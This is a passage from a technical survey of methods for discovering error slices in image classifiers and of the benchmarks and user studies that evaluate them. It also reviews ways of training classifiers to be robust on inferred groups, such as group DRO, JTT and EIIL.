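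SpotCheck calculates the false discovery rate over only as many of the top slices as are needed to reach the final discovery rate. Here that is the first two, so the false discovery rate is zero. Counting all four returned slices would make it 1/4, because one belongs to neither A nor B. SpotCheck also leaves out configurations in which the method found nothing. The researchers were this lenient because they let each method return up to ten slices when there were at most three to find. A developer who reads all ten should still expect more false leads than the published rates suggest.

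### From shapes to photographs

Plumb and colleagues tested four methods. PlaneSpot and Domino cluster embeddings, Spotlight searches for regions of high loss, and Barlow fits a decision tree. They then repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. The COCO classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. Some planted slices were a single kind of object, such as zebras, and others were combinations, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. A smaller experiment on OpenImages, another photograph collection, used single kinds of bird as the planted slices.

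| Method | Shapes: discovery rate | Shapes: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | Birds: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, and the table understates the drop. On COCO, the researchers lowered both thresholds to 0.5 because the task was harder, so a method could miss half of a slice, or return a group that was half irrelevant, and still be counted as finding the slice. On the bird photographs, a method needed to cover only 30% of a slice. Even with the lower thresholds, the best method missed about half of the planted slices on COCO.

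False discovery rates are not available for photographs. A classifier trained on real images probably has natural failures as well as planted ones, so a returned slice that matches no planted slice may still be a real failure.

The order of the methods also changed, with Spotlight ahead of Domino on shapes but far behind it on COCO, partly because Domino's CLIP embeddings suit photographs. PlaneSpot came first in all three tests, but its lead over Domino on COCO was only about twice the standard error of either score. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating SpotCheck's discovery rates as predictions for real data. They put more weight on its findings about which conditions make slices harder to find, because those they could retest on COCO had the same effect there.

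### What makes a slice hard to find

#### Several failures in one classifier

On the generated images, every method's discovery rate fell as the number of planted slices rose from one to three, and false discoveries became more common. To check this on COCO, the researchers trained another set of classifiers in which each planted slice was a single kind of object. Discovery rates again generally fell with more slices. Domino beat PlaneSpot when there was one slice but did worse when there were several.

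This matters for Domino's 36% result because, as Plumb and colleagues note, its benchmark tested classifiers that each had a single planted failure, and a real classifier is unlikely to have only one.

#### Merged failures

When a method missed a planted slice in SpotCheck, the researchers checked what had happened to its images. The table shows the average share with each outcome:

| Method | Not returned | In a correct slice | Merged with another failure | Mixed with unrelated images |
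|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |

A returned slice is "merged" if at least 80% of it came from planted slices, but from more than one. Suppose a returned slice is half zebras and half elephants with people. The classifier fails on everything in it, but the slice's precision is only 0.5 for each failure, so it matches neither by the stricter standard. A person looking at the images might separate the two groups or dismiss the slice as incoherent.

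Domino and Spotlight came close to finding many of the failures they missed. They put 38% and 46% of the images, respectively, in a correct slice, which was too few to cover the failure but might still have let a developer notice it. PlaneSpot put none of these images in a correct slice, but its misses may be easier to prevent because most of the merged slices that Plumb and colleagues inspected were visibly separate on its two-dimensional map.

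#### Narrow definitions

Every feature in SpotCheck has two values, so a slice defined by five features contains roughly 3% of the images, and one defined by seven contains less than 1%. All methods except Spotlight were worse at finding the narrower slices. On COCO, all four methods were worse at finding combinations of objects than single kinds of object.

Rare slices were the hardest type in Domino's benchmark too. Eyuboglu and colleagues also found weakly planted slices particularly difficult to discover, for example those with a low correlation or few wrong labels.

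#### The features that define the slice

The chance of finding a slice also depended on whether its definition involved stripes or a circle. All four methods did worse when the definition included the square's position. Plumb and colleagues could not test all of these effects on photographs because COCO has no labels for some features, such as an object's texture.

#### Settings

Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot all depend heavily on settings that a developer can't tune without already knowing the slices, and so does Barlow. On the 20 configurations reserved for tuning, Barlow found 7% of the planted slices with a tree of three levels, the depth its designers had used, and 48% with eleven levels. But the deeper tree can produce descriptions with up to eleven conditions instead of three, so Barlow loses much of the readability that is its main advantage over clustering.

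The methods' scores on generated images reflect settings chosen using known answers. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that their settings were probably not the best for COCO, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

### Newer methods and what their scores measure

MCSD, the method that links each image to its nearest neighbors, has the highest scores in a 2025 comparison on dcbench. Yu and colleagues report these values of precision-at-10:

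| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot, which came first on SpotCheck, ranks last here. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues gave the competing methods CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot was designed for the classifier's own features. The benchmarks also score methods differently, since precision-at-10 depends on the ten images a method ranks highest, whereas SpotCheck measures whether the method has captured most of a slice.

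MCSD's scores do not show how well it finds several failures at once. Because some of the listed slices turned out not to be failures, Yu and colleagues scored each method only on the slice where the classifier did worst. That was a reasonable way to clean up the benchmark, but it left only one target in each setting. Their only evidence on multiple failures is an illustration from CelebA, in which they removed MCSD's first slice of blond people, ran the method again, and got a second slice showing women in vintage styles.

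*CB-SLICE* (2026) comes closer to testing several failures. It uses four datasets with two known error slices each:

- **Waterbirds:** land birds on water and water birds on land.
- **CelebA:** men with blond hair and women with heavy makeup, for a classifier that predicts sex.
- **MetaShift:** cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- **MNIST-Sum:** two pairs of handwritten digits to be added. The researchers colored most pairs of 1s red, which makes uncolored pairs an error slice, and made pairs of 2s rare.

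For each known slice, the evaluation takes the best-matching returned slice, computes its precision-at-10, and averages the two results. A method that finds only one of the two failures therefore scores about 0.5. These are the results for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the label, when the two stages were trained one after the other:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
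|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CB-SLICE* | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The new method clearly finds both failures on most of these datasets, but the scores do not measure how much of each failure it finds. The paper's second score, the "matched ground-truth group frequency", is another kind of precision, although it sounds like recall. It is the fraction of images in the returned slice that belong to the known slice. If a known slice has 300 images and the method returns 20 of them and nothing else, both scores are perfect.

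The method also has limited recall because it groups only misclassified images. The Waterbirds model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so no group of its errors could contain more than about a fifth of that slice, which is too little to meet SpotCheck's 80% threshold. Searching only errors probably also raises the method's precision, and the paper suggests this as a reason for its lead over the other methods.

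The paper defends its choice of score by arguing that a measure of completeness would penalize a method for splitting a broad failure, such as blond men, into more specific ones. Splitting can be useful, but the discovery rate already allows for it by counting the pieces together, and penalizes a method only if large parts of the failure are missing from all of them.

Neither of these newer results therefore replaces SpotCheck's COCO experiment as a measure of how many failures a method finds when a classifier has several. The earlier comparison of FACTS with Domino also measured this, and recall was low for both methods.

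### Whether planted failures are a fair test

#### Planted and natural failures

Few natural failures can have arisen from mislabeling every training image in a slice. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme methods on 50 extra configurations. When they mislabeled half of each slice's training images, the classifier learned all its intended failures in 36 configurations. When they mislabeled 30%, the highest rate in Domino's benchmark, it did so in only five. Removing the slice from the training data never worked, because the networks correctly classified combinations of shapes they had never seen.

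SpotCheck's failures are therefore all of one kind and unusually severe. Its main trends also hold for photographs in the COCO experiment, but that experiment has the same limitation because the researchers planted its slices by mislabeling too. Domino's benchmark addresses this limitation better by including failures caused by scarce data and by shortcuts, which are closer to the natural failures that researchers have documented.

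Natural failures can also be milder and less sharply bounded than planted ones. An earlier study concluded that an ImageNet classifier recognizes tench, a freshwater fish, by the hands holding it, which suggests it should fail on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues collected new photographs from the web and found that the classifier was right on 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. "Tench without people" was therefore too broad a description, and even for underwater tench the error rate was only slightly higher. In another case, a classifier's confidence on baseball gloves declined gradually as the scenes looked less like a baseball field, with no clear point where the failure began. A planted slice has an exact boundary and, in SpotCheck, an error rate close to 100% inside it, so discovery rates on planted slices are probably higher than a developer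 should expect for natural ones.

#### Real failures that count as misses

A trained classifier may have coherent failures that nobody planted. If a method returns one of those instead of the planted slice, the benchmark records a miss, which makes the method look worse than it is.

The synthetic models that Eyuboglu and colleagues used avoid this problem because their errors outside the planted slice are random. Methods often scored higher on these models than on trained ones, which would be expected if the methods sometimes found unplanted failures in the trained models. But the synthetic models also tended to have larger accuracy gaps, which make slices easier to find, so the difference in scores does not show how often this happened. SpotCheck's classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices, so they had almost no other failures to find, but the problem remains on COCO.

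A classifier may also fail on only part of a planted slice. Suppose researchers plant a failure on zebras, but the classifier learns to fail only on those in tall grass. Its accuracy on all zebras may still be low enough to pass the check. A method that returned only the zebras in tall grass would have described the failure correctly, but it could score as a miss because it covered too little of the planted slice.

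#### Failures the classifier never learned

Training on wrong labels does not always produce the intended failure with photographs. In COCO, Plumb and colleagues required the share of target objects the classifier recognized to be at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside it. They dropped 25 of the 90 configurations because at least one slice did not meet this standard.

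Dropping those configurations was right because they had no failure to find, but the remaining ones were no longer a random selection. The researchers kept 26 of the 30 configurations with one planted slice and only 19 of the 30 with three. Narrow slices were also less likely to be planted successfully when there were several. They made up 54% of the successfully planted slices in classifiers with one slice and 40% in those with three. Because broad slices are easier to find, the COCO discovery rates are probably somewhat higher than they would be with the intended mix of narrow and broad slices.

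This imbalance could also have distorted the comparison between classifiers with few and many failures. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained the extra COCO classifiers, in which each planted slice was a single kind of object. They used another group, with one slice per classifier, to compare broad and narrow definitions. Both trends remained in these tests.

#### Failures that nobody labeled

Researchers working with photographs can plant a slice only if the dataset records the attribute that defines it. Yu and colleagues object that such a benchmark can't account for patterns its labels leave out. They propose measuring compactness, the average number of an image's nearest neighbors that are in the same slice, which needs no such labels. On dcbench, ranking the four methods by compactness gave nearly the same order as ranking them by precision. But compactness measures only whether a slice's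 images are close together in a particular embedding, so it can't show how many failures a method has missed.

Benchmarks that rely on labels also treat a slice as coherent only if its members share a recorded attribute. InfEmbed, from Wang and colleagues, instead groups errors by their cause. Its slice of vine snakes and analog clocks would match no attribute in a typical dataset, so a benchmark built from such attributes would score it as a false discovery.

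## Whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered slices

A slice is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. A developer who concludes that a car's detector misses stop signs in snow might collect more photographs from snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the detector does just as well in snow, the developer has wasted that effort, and retraining could make the detector worse elsewhere.

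Earlier studies rarely checked whether people's conclusions were correct. In Barlow's user study, practitioners proposed explanations for errors, but nobody tested whether the explanations were right. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran what they believe was the first study to test such conclusions for slice discovery methods.

### Checking 180 hypotheses

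The researchers trained a ResNet18 network to recognize objects in COCO photographs. They planted no failures because they wanted to study natural ones. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four baseline slices of randomly chosen misclassified images. The baseline imitates a developer who simply looks through errors. This gave 60 slices.

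Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without being told which source each slice came from. For each slice, they saw the 20 top-ranked images, with the model's errors outlined in red, and the model's overall accuracy on that object. They wrote one hypothesis about where the model underperforms, such as "giraffes with zebras", marked the images that fit it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. In total, the students wrote 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

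The researchers then checked each hypothesis:

1. They used CLIP to rank the test images of that object by similarity to the hypothesis.
2. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit, without knowing which images the model had got wrong or which method had produced the slice.
3. They compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to a plain description, such as "a photo of broccoli".
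4. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the matching images.

The researchers needed rules even to decide which images matched a description. For "people feeding a giraffe", an image had to show at least one person, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.

They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the students' hypotheses, and 51% of those hypotheses were correct. The share was 73% for hypotheses based on Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

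When Plumb and colleagues tested PlaneSpot and Domino on COCO, PlaneSpot found more planted slices. It scored lower than Domino here, which suggests that a method's results on planted slices may not predict how well people can use its output, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Students marked an average of 12.9 of the 20 images as fitting their hypothesis for Domino's slices and 12.8 for PlaneSpot's, compared with 8.8 for random errors. They also found both methods' slices easier to describe than the random errors. But hypotheses that fit more images were no more likely to be correct. Across both methods, 60% of the hypotheses that fit at least 15 images were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses.

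Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods look for errors and so return an unrepresentative sample of each group. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, the model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, but a method that returns only the failures makes the model's accuracy on that group look like zero. If the model is right on 92% of zebra photographs in general, its accuracy on those with people is only two points lower.

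A developer can catch this mistake by testing the description on a new sample, chosen without regard to the model's errors. Among 40 randomly chosen photographs of zebras with people, the model would make about four errors. The description would pass the 20-point test only if the model made at least 12, which would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 such samples. The original failures may still have a narrower cause, such as people standing in front of the zebras. Once the developer knows that the first description is wrong, they can look for a better one.

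### Different people see different patterns

All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The standard was generous, because a pair of descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought it was. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent.

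Two people can describe the same slice differently and both be correct. In a pilot study, people who could describe slices freely often named two groups at once, such as silhouetted giraffes and giraffes next to a striped animal. The main study asked for a single concept, so two students who saw the same mixed slice may have picked different parts of it. Slices that merge separate failures were common in the SpotCheck benchmark. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams could use such disagreement by discussing several hypotheses for each slice.

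### How much the results depend on the test

Finding a fair sample of matching images is difficult. CLIP seems to favor clear, typical views, which are often easier to recognize. The model recognized broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. The main test therefore compared one retrieved sample with another.

The researchers also tried two alternatives. The first compared the matching images with all images of the object. The second did the same, but ranked images by how much better they fit the hypothesis than the object's name alone. The table shows the share of hypotheses that each test counted as correct:

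| Source of slice | Main test | Compared with all images | Compared with all images, with the new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order of the methods never changed, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage. In a small trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the images retrieved with the new ranking fit the hypothesis, compared with 48% with the original ranking. But the model's accuracy on the fitting images was 30% with the new ranking and 47% with the original. A developer could therefore accept or reject the same hypothesis depending on how they searched for images.

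The test has other weaknesses. The matching images came from the same test set as the slices, so they could include the very errors that prompted a hypothesis, making it look more correct. This may have helped Domino most, since it also uses CLIP to group images. Small samples also make the accuracy estimates noisy. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, the standard error with 15 images is about 12 percentage points. Dropping hypotheses with fewer than 15 matches removed the rarest groups, where failures are among the most likely to go unnoticed.

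The study covered one model, five kinds of object and 15 students. Each student wrote 12 hypotheses, so the 136 results are not independent. Radiologists or content moderators might interpret slices from their own fields better than students interpret everyday photographs.

### Letting people test ideas as they go

Several students wanted to see more than the 20 images on the screen, and one wanted to retrieve others to check the hypothesis. SemSlicer allows this for text by finding every example that fits a description. Some image tools build testing into the search.

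#### Searching for failures in rounds

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* introduces AdaVision, which starts with a user's description of a group of images instead of a slice. AdaVision retrieves matching images from the web collection LAION-5B, and the user marks whether the model handled each one correctly. AdaVision then uses these answers to look for images more likely to cause errors. After several rounds, the user can refine the description or try another, including ones suggested by a language model.

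In user studies with 40 participants, people found close to twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that did not adapt to their answers. ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, failed on 28.5% of new images that matched descriptions from AdaVision's users, compared with 7% to 9% for descriptions generated by Domino. One of Domino's descriptions of brooms made sense, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

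The comparison with Domino does not isolate the benefit of testing ideas interactively, because people wrote one set of descriptions and software wrote the other. The comparison with the non-adaptive version is better evidence of that benefit. Fresh images matter for AdaVision too, because each round steers the search toward errors and the failure rate a user sees during it will tend to be too high.

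#### Looking for counterexamples

Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking hypotheses retrieve images similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. They propose looking for counterexamples instead, to reduce confirmation bias. *VLSlice*, a tool by Slyman, Kahng and Lee, does something similar. It looks for biased associations in CLIP itself, so it needs no labels.

The user enters two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". VLSlice ranks a set of images by how well CLIP thinks they match each caption, then calculates

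Δ = percentile rank for "CEO" − percentile rank for "person".

A positive Δ means that CLIP associates the image with "CEO" more than expected from how well the image matches "person". VLSlice groups images that look alike and have similar values of Δ. The user builds a slice from these groups and can ask for more groups that look similar, or for "counterfactual" groups, which look similar but have the opposite sign of Δ.

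For example, a user who has collected images of people with glasses might conclude that CLIP associates glasses with being a CEO. The similar groups seem to confirm this because they show more masculine-looking people with glasses. But a counterfactual group of feminine-looking people with glasses has a negative Δ, so glasses alone cannot explain the pattern.

Slyman, Kahng and Lee randomly assigned 22 people with machine-learning experience to VLSlice or to a plain list of images sorted by Δ. Each person spent 15 minutes looking for slices related to CEOs and 15 minutes on what CLIP associates with a "nice house". VLSlice users collected about 85 more images per task (p = 0.017). To measure coherence, the researchers hid unrelated images in the slices and asked annotators to find them. The annotators' F1 score was 0.215 higher for slices made with VLSlice (p = 0.006). The two groups did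 not differ significantly in the number of slices or in how many relevant images they missed.

People who used the plain list were confident in their slices, but the slices were often narrower than their names. Many labeled a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. One VLSlice user collected a similar set, realized from the tool's suggestions that it showed "men in suits", and then searched separately for women's formal clothing.

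These results show that VLSlice helps people build larger, more coherent slices. They are weaker evidence that it helps people draw correct conclusions, since coherence did not predict correctness in the study by Johnson and colleagues. Slyman and colleagues also warn against using VLSlice to argue that a model has no bias, because VLSlice can miss images that the model fails to connect with the first caption.

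#### When the test repeats the selection

*VISLIX* (2025) presents an interactive tool for models that locate objects in images. Six industry experts on driver assistance and self-driving systems each tried it for half an hour. One expert suspected that a car detector did badly in snow, searched for "Car in the snow weather", and adjusted the results until they included five false alarms and eight missed cars. In this group, 38% of the model's detections were correct and it found 27% of the cars, compared with about 80% and 78% for the whole validation set.

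This confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because the percentages imply that the group contained only three correct detections. VISLIX searches descriptions of the detector's mistakes, so it would not retrieve a snowy photograph in which the detector made no mistakes. The test therefore appears to repeat the error in the zebra example. To find out whether snow matters, the expert would need a sample drawn from all snowy photographs.

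The experts generally liked VISLIX, but two found its automatic explanations superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. According to one, towels and pillows caused a dog detector's false alarms, but the more likely reason was that the detector had found only part of each dog.

Other recent studies mainly report what users discovered or preferred. In think-aloud sessions, *Divisi*, the tool for searching tables, helped 13 practitioners find surprising patterns and explore the data more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners which slice discovery method they preferred. Neither kind of evidence shows whether people's conclusions about a model are true.

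### Applying a correct description to new cases

An accurate description helps only if people can tell which cases it covers. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students and their friends, read 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the model for each. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

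The descriptions came from an earlier method that clusters embeddings and asks a language model to describe each cluster. In a separate test, this method recovered known failure patterns only moderately well, with an average score of at most 3.25 out of 5. Even so, 18 of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would fail (p = 0.0009). An earlier study found no benefit from the same descriptions, but it measured how often people answered correctly with the model's help, and people can know that the model is unreliable on a question without being able to answer it themselves.

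No comparison group judged the questions twice without studying the descriptions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell on four subjects, including a drop from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. On those four, participants seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions.

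## Training more robust classifiers on inferred groups

Once an algorithm has divided the training data into groups, a developer can retrain the classifier to do better on the weakest ones. Nobody has to describe the groups, so this avoids the difficulty people have in interpreting slices. Researchers usually measure success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. In the standard benchmarks, a group is a combination of a class and an attribute, such as water birds on land backgrounds.

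### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Suppose the training data has *m* groups. Group *j* makes up a share *p*ⱼ of the data, and the classifier's average loss on it is *L*ⱼ. Standard training looks for the classifier that will

minimize *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*L*ₘ.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, drops the shares and looks only at the worst group:

minimize max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ).

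For example, suppose 95% of the water birds in a dataset appear on water and 5% on land, and training has to choose between two classifiers:

| | Error rate on water | Error rate on land | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1% | 40% | 2.95% |
| Classifier B | 4% | 10% | 4.3% |

If each error counts as a loss of 1, A is better under standard training because its average loss is lower. B is better under group DRO because its worst error rate is 10% instead of 40%. The algorithm keeps adjusting each group's weight during training so that groups with a high loss count for more.

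But a large neural network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero on every group and leaves almost no difference between the two objectives. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs. With ordinary settings, both objectives gave nearly perfect accuracy on the training images but only 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. Group DRO helped once they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. With early stopping, worst-group test accuracy was 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for standard training.

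### Using clusters as groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. GEORGE, the method that clusters each class separately, uses its clusters as the labels to train a new classifier with group DRO. It then keeps the version of that classifier with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster, so it never needs the true groups.

Sohoni and colleagues clustered a classifier's features and used the clusters as groups for training with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.3% on CelebA, so the clusters achieved about 27% of the improvement that true labels gave. Clustering BiT embeddings instead of the classifier's own features raised the CelebA result to 87.3%, or about 96% of that improvement, but did not help on the other three datasets.

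GEORGE did not improve skin-lesion classification. On lesions without a colored patch, the AUC was 0.922 with standard training and 0.912 with GEORGE, while the overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927. Better clusters would not have produced much gain over standard training, since group DRO with the true group labels scored only 0.923 on lesions without a patch. These lesions may be harder to classify.

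GEORGE's gains could come from its new training objective or from better selection of which version of the model to keep. To separate the two, Sohoni and colleagues used the true groups in the validation set to select the version for both standard training and GEORGE. On Waterbirds, standard training then reached 68.8% and GEORGE 83.8%, so the objective made a large difference.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

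Other methods skip the clustering and treat a first model's mistakes as a rough guide to the weak groups. The simplest is Just Train Twice, or JTT, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*:

1. It trains a standard classifier for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. It collects the training examples that this classifier gets wrong.
3. It trains a new classifier on data in which each of those examples appears many times.

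The first step stops early because a fully trained network might make no training errors. The four common benchmarks used for testing include MultiNLI, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are a shortcut, and CivilComments, where it detects toxic comments.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
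| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO with true labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO.

#### Why a rough group is often good enough

JTT's list of mistakes describes the weak group poorly. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the images of water birds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the list. GEORGE's best-matching cluster was about equally imprecise.

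Such a list still helps because it contains the weak group at a much higher rate than the full dataset does. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show water birds on land. The percentages above imply a list of about 257 images, including 49 of the 56. If JTT repeats each listed image 50 times, the training data grows to about 17,400 images, of which about 2,460 show water birds on land. This raises the group's share from 1.2% to 14%, even though four-fifths of the repeated images come from other groups.

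Liu and colleagues also replaced every image on the list with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The new classifier therefore benefited from the mix of groups on the list, and it mattered little which images represented each group.

#### Training two networks together

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, observed that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the correct rule. They colored handwritten digits so that the color matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit was only 50.3% accurate when the colors no longer matched, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the shortcut. When the task was to name the color instead, the network ignored the digit and its accuracy barely dropped. Networks also learned the harmful shortcuts before they learned the exceptions.

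Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at the same time and pushes one toward the shortcut. If that network gives the correct class a probability of *p*, its loss is

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*,

where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies an example's effect on training by *p*^*q*. At *q* = 0.5, an example with *p* = 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual effect and one with *p* = 0.09 keeps only 30%, so the network concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. The other network gives each example the weight

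weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + other network's loss).

A typical image with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2, while an exception with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. When colors matched the digits in 99.5% of training images, accuracy on digits with unrelated colors rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the color labels, reached 59.7%.

#### Splitting the data into environments

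Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced a method called EIIL. It uses a first model to divide the training data into two "environments" in which that model's features mean different things. If *Φ*(*x*) stands for the features and *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the environments, EIIL looks for the division that most strongly violates

E[*y* | *Φ*(*x*), *e*₁] = E[*y* | *Φ*(*x*), *e*₂].

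Suppose the first model looks only at the background. EIIL would sort images of birds on their usual backgrounds into one environment and the exceptions into the other. A water background then always means a water bird in the first environment and a land bird in the second. A new classifier that has to do well in both cannot rely on the background.

Using these environments as groups for group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups. On CivilComments, it rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% using the true groups. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster version of EIIL that separated the first model's errors from its correct predictions, as JTT does.

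EIIL can also make a good classifier worse. Another experiment with colored digits varied the share of training labels that were wrong. When more than 20% were wrong, color predicted the label better than shape did, the first model relied on color, and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the first model relied on shape and standard training did well, but EIIL failed because it treated shape, the correct feature, as the shortcut.

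### Group labels for choosing settings

These methods need no group labels for the training data, but someone still has to choose settings such as when to stop training and how often to repeat each mistake. Liu and colleagues made these choices using a validation set with group labels, then tested what happened if they used average validation accuracy instead:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without |
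|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues had measured 60.0% and 41.1% for standard training with ordinary settings. Without group labels, JTT therefore kept almost none of its gain, and Learning from Failure did worse than standard training. EIIL's CivilComments result also relied on group labels, while its Waterbirds result used settings from earlier work where possible. GEORGE's settings, by contrast, were chosen without validation group labels.

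JTT did just as well with only 119 labeled validation images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA. But the developer must suspect that the background matters before labeling it.

### What the data cannot reveal

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify which features are shortcuts, so there is also a theoretical reason why these methods need outside information.

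Their example has two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a label *Y*, each equal to 0 or 1. The training data contains these combinations:

| Which features match the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only *X*₁ | 11.25% |
| Only *X*₂ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In the merged data, *X*₁ matches the label 75% of the time and *X*₂ matches it 85% of the time. *X*₁ may be the real cause, with a reliability of 75% in both halves of the data, while *X*₂ is a shortcut that matched the label 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. Or *X*₂ may be the real cause, with a reliability of 85% in both halves, while *X*₁ matched the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Both cases produce the same merged table. The correct classifier uses *X*₁ in the first case and *X*₂ in the second, but no algorithm can determine from the table which case applies.

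Lin and colleagues tested this with colored digits, making shape the real cause of the label in one dataset and color the real cause in the other. EIIL was 67.2% accurate on new data in the first case and 17.8% in the second, while standard training was 14.5% and 80.1% accurate. A method given which half of the dataset each image came from did well on both, at 66.4% and 84.7%. In practice, the time or place of each observation may provide enough information of this kind.

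Researchers can find an error slice despite the theorem, because they can measure accuracy on X-rays without chest drains. The data alone cannot establish that the classifier should ignore the drain, which a radiologist knows because a drain is a treatment. A named slice lets a person supply that knowledge, while JTT and EIIL rely on the assumption that whatever a network learns first is a shortcut.

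### Simpler methods that do as well

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, noticed that most standard benchmarks have very unequal classes. For example, only 15% of the faces in CelebA are blond. So they tried sampling every class equally often, which requires no first model and no groups. Averaged over the four benchmarks in the JTT experiments, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with balanced classes, 74.1% with JTT and 73.5% with standard training.

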